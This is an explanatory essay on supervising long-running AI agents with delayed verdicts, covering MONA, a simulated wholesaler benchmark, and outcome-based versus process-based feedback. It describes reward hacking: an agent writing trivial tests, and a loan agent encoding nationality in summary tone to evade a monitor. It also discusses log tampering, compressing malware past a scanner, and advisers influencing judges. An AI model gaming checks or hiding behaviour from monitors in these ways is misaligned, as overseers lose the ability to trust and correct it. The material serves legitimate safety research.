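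Developers have begun to test for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) has added to its safety framework an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and has run related tests on Gemini 3 Pro. These tests measure how well a misused model can manipulate people in direct conversation. The battery funder worries instead that training on verdicts could make its adviser more likely to try to influence the panel without anyone asking it to.

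### Why hindsight can both reduce and reward manipulation

These arguments are compatible with the shopping experiments, in which feedback after simulated consequences produced a more honest chatbot. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by creating false expectations. Delaying the rating removes this gain, because the customer has seen the product by then, but it also gives the chatbot an opportunity to change what the customer values before the rating.

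Some made-up ratings out of ten illustrate both effects. The last column gives the rating of an outside judge who sees the real consequences and is free of the adviser's influence.

| Type of advice | Rating straight away | Rating after five years | Outside judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Advice that exaggerates | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Advice that changes what the judge values | 5 | 9 | 2 |

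Training on immediate ratings favours exaggeration, and training on five-year ratings favours changing the judge. Only the outside judge's ratings favour sound advice.

The shop chatbot had almost no opportunity to change its judges, because the sessions were short and the researchers set the customers' requirements. Judging in hindsight therefore removes the gain from creating false expectations and adds little opportunity to gain by changing the judge. In the advertisement example, by contrast, the viewer knows all the facts but no longer has the same preferences.

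Simulated consequences also have an advantage over real ones. A person in 2026 who reads a simulation of the next five years and then rates the advice can consider its simulated consequences without having been changed by living through those years. This advantage disappears if the developer takes the rating from a simulated person whose values have changed during the simulation. A developer who makes simulated users more realistic by letting their tastes develop should therefore take care over who gives the final score.

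How much an AI adviser influences the later judgment depends on what the judges are rating and how much contact they have with the adviser. A customer can check a television's resolution whatever the chatbot said about it. Judging which of two research projects was better depends far more on values, and battery experts who consult the adviser every day for five years may adopt its priorities without noticing.

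### Keeping the 2031 panel out of reach

The funder can make the panel harder to influence by choosing its members late. If it names ten judges in 2026, a lobbyist who persuades six of them has a majority. If it waits until 2031 and draws ten names at random from 400 qualified experts, a lobbyist who has persuaded 20 of the 400 will have half a seat on average. But random selection doesn't protect against an adviser that all 400 experts use.

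To detect that kind of influence, the funder could ask a randomly chosen half of the experts not to use the adviser before 2031, then compare the two groups' verdicts. Suppose the experts who used it rate the battery project 8.1 on average, and the others rate it 6.9. The difference of 1.2 points is an estimate of the adviser's direct influence. This estimate would leave out any influence that reached the other experts through their colleagues.

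The difference might come from useful knowledge, so the funder could ask the users to list the facts behind their ratings, have an independent laboratory check the list, and show the confirmed facts to the experts who hadn't used the adviser. If those experts' average rises from 6.9 to 7.9, most of the difference was information the adviser had helped to spread. If it stays near 6.9, the adviser has probably changed its users' values or left them with beliefs the laboratory couldn't confirm, and the funder shouldn't train on the users' verdicts until it knows which.

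## Supervising long-running agents with late verdicts

Late verdicts have uses besides training an adviser, and the choice among them matters most when the adviser works for a long time between checks. Suppose the 5,000 actions behind the battery recommendation take the adviser six weeks and include messages to experts. When the panel rules in 2031, the funder could use the verdict in any of the following ways.

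| Use of the verdict | What the verdict changes | What the adviser's training could gain from influencing the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the agent | The adviser's policy | A higher reward |
| Training an early judge | The model that approves or rejects later advisers' steps | A more lenient judge for those advisers |
| Choosing an oversight procedure | The rules for supervising later advisers | The survival of a procedure that suits the adviser |
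| Evaluation only | Nothing in training | Nothing, as long as the funder doesn't retrain in response |

The uses lower in the table put less pressure on the verdict, but they also teach the adviser less.

### Ninety mornings at a buying desk

Rewarding an agent for delayed results is easiest to study in a simulation, where a quarter of a year passes in hours. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put AI agents in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. Each morning for 90 days, the agent starts a new conversation with only its notebook and the business's records. It can make up to 60 tool calls a day to search the records, compare suppliers and place orders. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 26 model calls a day, or 2,300 over the 90 days. The score is the change in the value of the business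 over that period.

Many mistakes take weeks to show. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't include the shoppers who left with nothing. In two-thirds of the tasks, restaurants that receive less than they ordered also order less later, and the business can lose two-thirds of their orders after three weeks of 10% shortfalls. The agent can cover a restaurant's shortfall by having the missing goods bought locally, but they cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price, which leaves less cash for future stock.

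Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a script based on wholesalers' practices made $10,795. The agents sometimes understood a problem without dealing with it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, played by nine of the models, in which restaurants reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had reduced orders. It protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69.

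### Restarting a past morning

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the results of its decisions:

1. Take the record of a quarter that a leading model has already played, and pick a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. Replay the earlier days exactly, which restores the stock, cash, customers and records of that morning.
3. Have Qwen continue from there to the end of the quarter four times.
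4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes and earns more than the original run did, and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust the model to make the actions in the winning continuations more likely.

The continuations have the same past as the original run and face the same later chance events, so a difference in profit comes from the agents' decisions and not from an unusually busy week. In one group, the original run had lost $3,632.

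| Continuation | Profit for the quarter | Compared with the original run | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$2,725 | +$907 | 1 | +1 |
| B | −$2,883 | +$748 | 1 | +1 |
| C, which dropped its customer protection | −$3,725 | −$94 | 0 | −1 |
| D, which ran out of cash | −$3,737 | −$105 | 0 | −1 |

Each continuation's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by that average. If only one of the four continuations wins, it gets +3 and the others get −1. The model learns nothing from a group if all four win or all four lose, as happened in eight of the 16 groups.

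Restarting late in the quarter also makes credit assignment easier, because each result covers five to 30 mornings instead of 90. Every action in that period still gets the same credit. The battery funder can't use this method, since nobody can restore the situation of 2026 and fund the recycling project instead.

The yes-or-no reward worked better than one based on profit in dollars. With the dollar reward, a crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000, so if one continuation crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even when they had earned thousands of dollars less than the original run. On the same starting mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, but was 94% with yes-or-no rewards. The two versions also scaled rewards differently, so the crashes may not explain the whole gap.

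Two attempts to avoid waiting for the end of the quarter failed. The researchers first rewarded the agent separately for each morning's onion order. The reward rose but the 90-day profit fell, because products share delivery fees and cash, and today's order affects how old tomorrow's stock is. They also trained a related model to copy 65,235 tool calls from the most profitable runs. This model broke down before the end of the quarter in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the original run.

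### What the training changed

The researchers kept one business out of the study until the end. The trained and untrained models then each played 12 quarters in it, with the same instructions.

| Type of quarter | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −$4,748 | −$3,557 | +$1,191 |
| Restaurants react to shortfalls | −$2,641 | −$1,578 | +$1,063 |
| Restaurants react and a supplier becomes unreliable | −$10,564 | −$8,352 | +$2,212 |
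| All 12 quarters | −$5,984 | −$4,495 | +$1,489 |

The average gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133 and a 95% interval from about −$700 to +$3,700, so it could be due to chance. About 60% of the gain comes from a single quarter, in which the untrained model lost $13,913 and the trained one lost $3,182.

The change in behaviour is clearer. The untrained model switched off customer protection 5.8 times a quarter and the trained model once. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. Both models recognised the effect of empty shelves about equally often (85% and 86%), so the training seems to have made the model more consistent but no better at recognising that effect.

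Consistency was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, which made an average profit of $1,969 in the same business. The trained model protected its customers but carried too little stock to do so cheaply.

An earlier test on a different business gives less reason for confidence. The trained model came out $1,203 ahead, but only because one of the untrained model's quarters crashed and was counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained model earned more, and the selection rule the researchers had set picked it over the trained one.

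In that business, changes to the written instructions improved the untrained model's average by about $9,800, partly by preventing crashes. Some of the new instructions came from people who had studied the results of other businesses. So late results were probably more useful as lessons for people than as a reward for the model. The funder could likewise have experts study its verdicts and then judge the adviser's plans in advance.

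### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method around judging plans in advance. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

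r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns to take each step because the overseer expects the step to be useful. A reward that arrives at step 50 has no effect on what the agent learns about step 10.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. For example, an agent might fake a laboratory's records in March and cite them in June. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer, so MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step.

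In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that the overseer may consult a prediction market or spend thousands of hours on research before approving an action, but must not check how the action turned out. In the discussion below the post, Shah suggests that one step of a computer-using agent could cover about 100 small actions, such as clicks. At that rate, the funder's adviser would need 50 approvals for its 5,000 actions. Larger steps would need fewer approvals but leave more room for a trick within a single step.

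### Easy tests and coded summaries

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model had to turn a description of a programming problem into ten tests, and then write code that passed them. A second model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. This score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed, so the first model had an incentive to write tests that were easy to pass.

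| | Test score × 0.1 | Share of tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests and an honest attempt | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Ten trivial tests and trivial code | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the total, so trivial tests earn more reward. MONA gives that step only the 0.09, which is the same in both rows. The agents behaved as this predicts. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on good tests held out of training.

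The loan experiment made cheating more profitable. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. It earned 1 for a decision that matched the answer key and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while judging by income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. The best possible average without using nationality is therefore

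0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

compared with 1 for an agent that uses it.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's $5,000 loan as small compared with her income, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it added that the loan was still significant because she had little left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Both agents had received the same rewards for each step.

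### An approval that checked the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of a model read each summary and make the loan decision, and they used the score of that decision as the new approval for the summary. The agent still learned one step at a time, and it couldn't arrange a code with its future self because a different model made the decision.

Multi-step reward hacking returned anyway. The agent wrote more negative summaries for English applicants, and the frozen model rejected those applicants more often, without any coordination between the two. Freezing the second model had not decoupled the feedback, because its decisions still depended on the summary's tone. The approval rewarded whatever led to a high score, without requiring the overseer to understand why it did.

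Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They expect the methods that depend more on outcomes to be less safe, but they leave most of the ranking untested.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | Rejects any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | The overseer may be wrong |
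| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee a successful trick without mentioning that it is a trick |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards almost any trick that the simulator allows |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

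### A judge trained on late verdicts

A judge trained on past late verdicts would most resemble the prediction market in this list. It would approve actions before their consequences happen, but it would have learned to predict which actions earn good verdicts, including any that earned them dishonestly. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing what was wrong with it. A judge trained on the results of old loans could make the same mistake.

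Whether the judge rewards the trick depends largely on who produced the old cases. If people wrote neutral summaries for all of them, tone would not predict correct decisions in the training data, and the judge would not learn to reward it. If the cases came from an agent that had already learned the trick, the judge would learn to approve it. This is an argument for training the funder's early judge on decisions people made before any AI adviser was involved, although such a judge might respond unpredictably to a new kind of trick.

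The loan experiment doesn't show how serious the problem would be. Its approval came from running each summary through to a scored decision, whereas a trained judge would generalise from a limited number of old cases and might miss a subtle code. The task had only two steps, and the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far weaker than the agents of late 2026. The answer key was also designed to reward discrimination. A panel that looked carefully for unfair treatment would give better verdicts than that key, if it could detect it.

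*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned judge in a simpler setting. The agent moves boxes on a small grid and should push exactly one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. In the original experiment's data, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the overseer with two models, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best of these agents never used the trick, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

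Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating proves little. Heath's judge also learned from records showing which attempts were tricks, and a panel that had been deceived couldn't supply such records.

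### Outcomes or process

MONA is part of a longer dispute about whether to train AI systems on the results of their work (outcome-based feedback) or on how good the work looks to someone who examines it (process-based feedback). A company that wants an AI system to write software could judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain it, or by running it and seeing whether users complain in the first hour. Running the code is usually the better test, particularly when the system knows more about software than its reviewers do.

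The AI safety argument against training on outcomes starts with the short test of judging code by its first hour's results. This test rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides complaints or alters the logs. If the company discovers the tampering a month later and trains the system not to do it, the system may learn to leave the logs alone, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody would discover within a month. In the second case, the company has trained a system to plan a month ahead when it only wanted help with a short task. Training against tampering discovered even later would extend that period further.

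Suppose that of 1,000 possible versions of the system, 900 tamper in ways the company discovers within a month, 60 are honest, and 40 tamper in ways it doesn't discover. Discarding every version it catches raises the honest share from 6% to 60%. But the other 40% are the versions that hide their tampering best, and another month of the same checks wouldn't remove any of them.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with monitors. If an agent meant to make money starts sending out malicious software, a basic scanner will probably detect it. If developers then use the scanner's alarms in training, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

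One reply is that the tampering would cost companies money, as a dishonest employee would, so they would notice it and have good reason to find the cause. Defenders of the argument answer that retraining on the visible failures is cheap and makes them disappear, so a company under competitive pressure may do that without looking for the cause. Another reply is that companies will divide work among many AI systems with simple, measurable goals, and have some of them look for faults in the work of others. This should help while people can follow the arguments between the systems, but it helps less when they can't, as when someone who can't program watches two senior engineers disagree.

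The most serious objection to process-based feedback is that it makes more work for overseers and keeps the agent from learning some good strategies. Suppose an agent sends an email to a supplier. With outcome-based feedback, the overseer can wait for the supplier's answer before giving a reward. With MONA, somebody has to predict now whether the email will help, and do the same for every other step. The agent also won't learn a good strategy if its overseers don't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

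The onion orders at the simulated wholesaler show the harm of judging single steps badly. The reward for each order ignored delivery fees and cash, and a human approver who overlooked them would have done the same damage. A good overseer can keep the loss small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals what an expert would go on to achieve after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert, as measured by the reward. But if an expert could estimate this accurately for every step of a five-year project, there would be little need for the panel.

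Letting the overseer watch the whole task before approving or rejecting each step restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove, although the overseer no longer has to predict. If 20 steps lead the overseer to overrate the final result, the overseer will approve all 20. Hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues used to make their shopping chatbot more honest, has this weakness over longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues think that judging in advance, combined with other methods for catching single-step hacks, will be safer for very capable systems.

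Supporters of approval also argue that an overseer's mistakes are less dangerous than those of a reward based on outcomes. An overseer who slightly misjudges the value of an email will still object when the agent is about to break into a supplier's computer, whereas a reward for low prices may encourage the break-in. Critics reply that an overseer can only judge a novel strategy by predicting its results, so an agent that misleads the overseer about those results will get approval for harmful steps too.

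For most present uses, outcomes seem to be the better guide. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, reasoning that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The case for approval is strongest where an undetected failure would be very harmful and the agent can affect the evidence. Critics argue that, in practice, developers who can see the hacking can correct it directly, while those who can't will see only that MONA makes their agent look worse.

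### The battery adviser under each use

If the funder rewards the adviser directly for a favourable verdict in 2031, the reward could reinforce a misleading message the adviser sent to a future panel member as much as a useful calculation. By then the funder will also have replaced the adviser several times. Direct reward is more reasonable for tasks that finish within weeks and have results the agent can't fake.

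If the funder trains an early judge, the adviser can get feedback on each of its 50 steps in 2026. Suppose past panels approved 75% of projects with a well-known industrial partner and 60% of the others, only because the partners had promoted their projects to the panel. The judge will rate projects with such a partner 15 percentage points higher, and the adviser will learn to favour them. With MONA, the adviser would gain nothing by starting a five-year campaign to influence the 2031 panel, because it would receive the judge's approvals before the campaign could work. Training the judge to predict measurements instead of the panel's opinion would reduce the remaining bias towards well-known partners.

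To choose between two oversight procedures, the funder could randomly assign each decision to one of them. The first requires a single expert to approve the adviser's steps, and the second requires two experts to agree. If panels later endorse 50% of the decisions made under the first procedure and 60% of those made under the second, the funder needs about 200 verdicts on each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. At 200 decisions a year, it would have them seven years after it started.

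Verdicts used only to choose between two procedures have little influence over the adviser. The choice carries at most one bit of information, whereas training on 400 yes-or-no verdicts could use up to 400 bits. But the verdicts could still favour the wrong procedure. If two experts talk to the adviser every day and later influence the panel, their procedure may win because it spread the adviser's opinions. If the funder tried 1,000 procedures and kept the one with the best verdicts, the choice would carry up to ten bits, and the funder would be more likely to pick a procedure that exploits the panel.

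In the evaluation-only approach, the funder keeps the panels' verdicts out of training and compares them with the experts' early approvals. Suppose the experts approved 70% of an early adviser's recommendations and 90% of a later one's, but the panels endorsed 60% in both cases. The later adviser has probably learned to please the experts. Hidden tests similarly showed that the programming agent's code was worse than its training reward suggested.

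This check works only if the funder doesn't use it to choose between advisers. Suppose the funder tests ten versions of an adviser on 100 verdicts each, and every version has a true endorsement rate of 60%. The best one will score about 67% or 68% by luck. If the funder keeps that version and reports that score, the report will overstate the adviser's quality, and an unbiased estimate will require new decisions and another five-year wait. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by developing their agent on one business and keeping another for a single final test.
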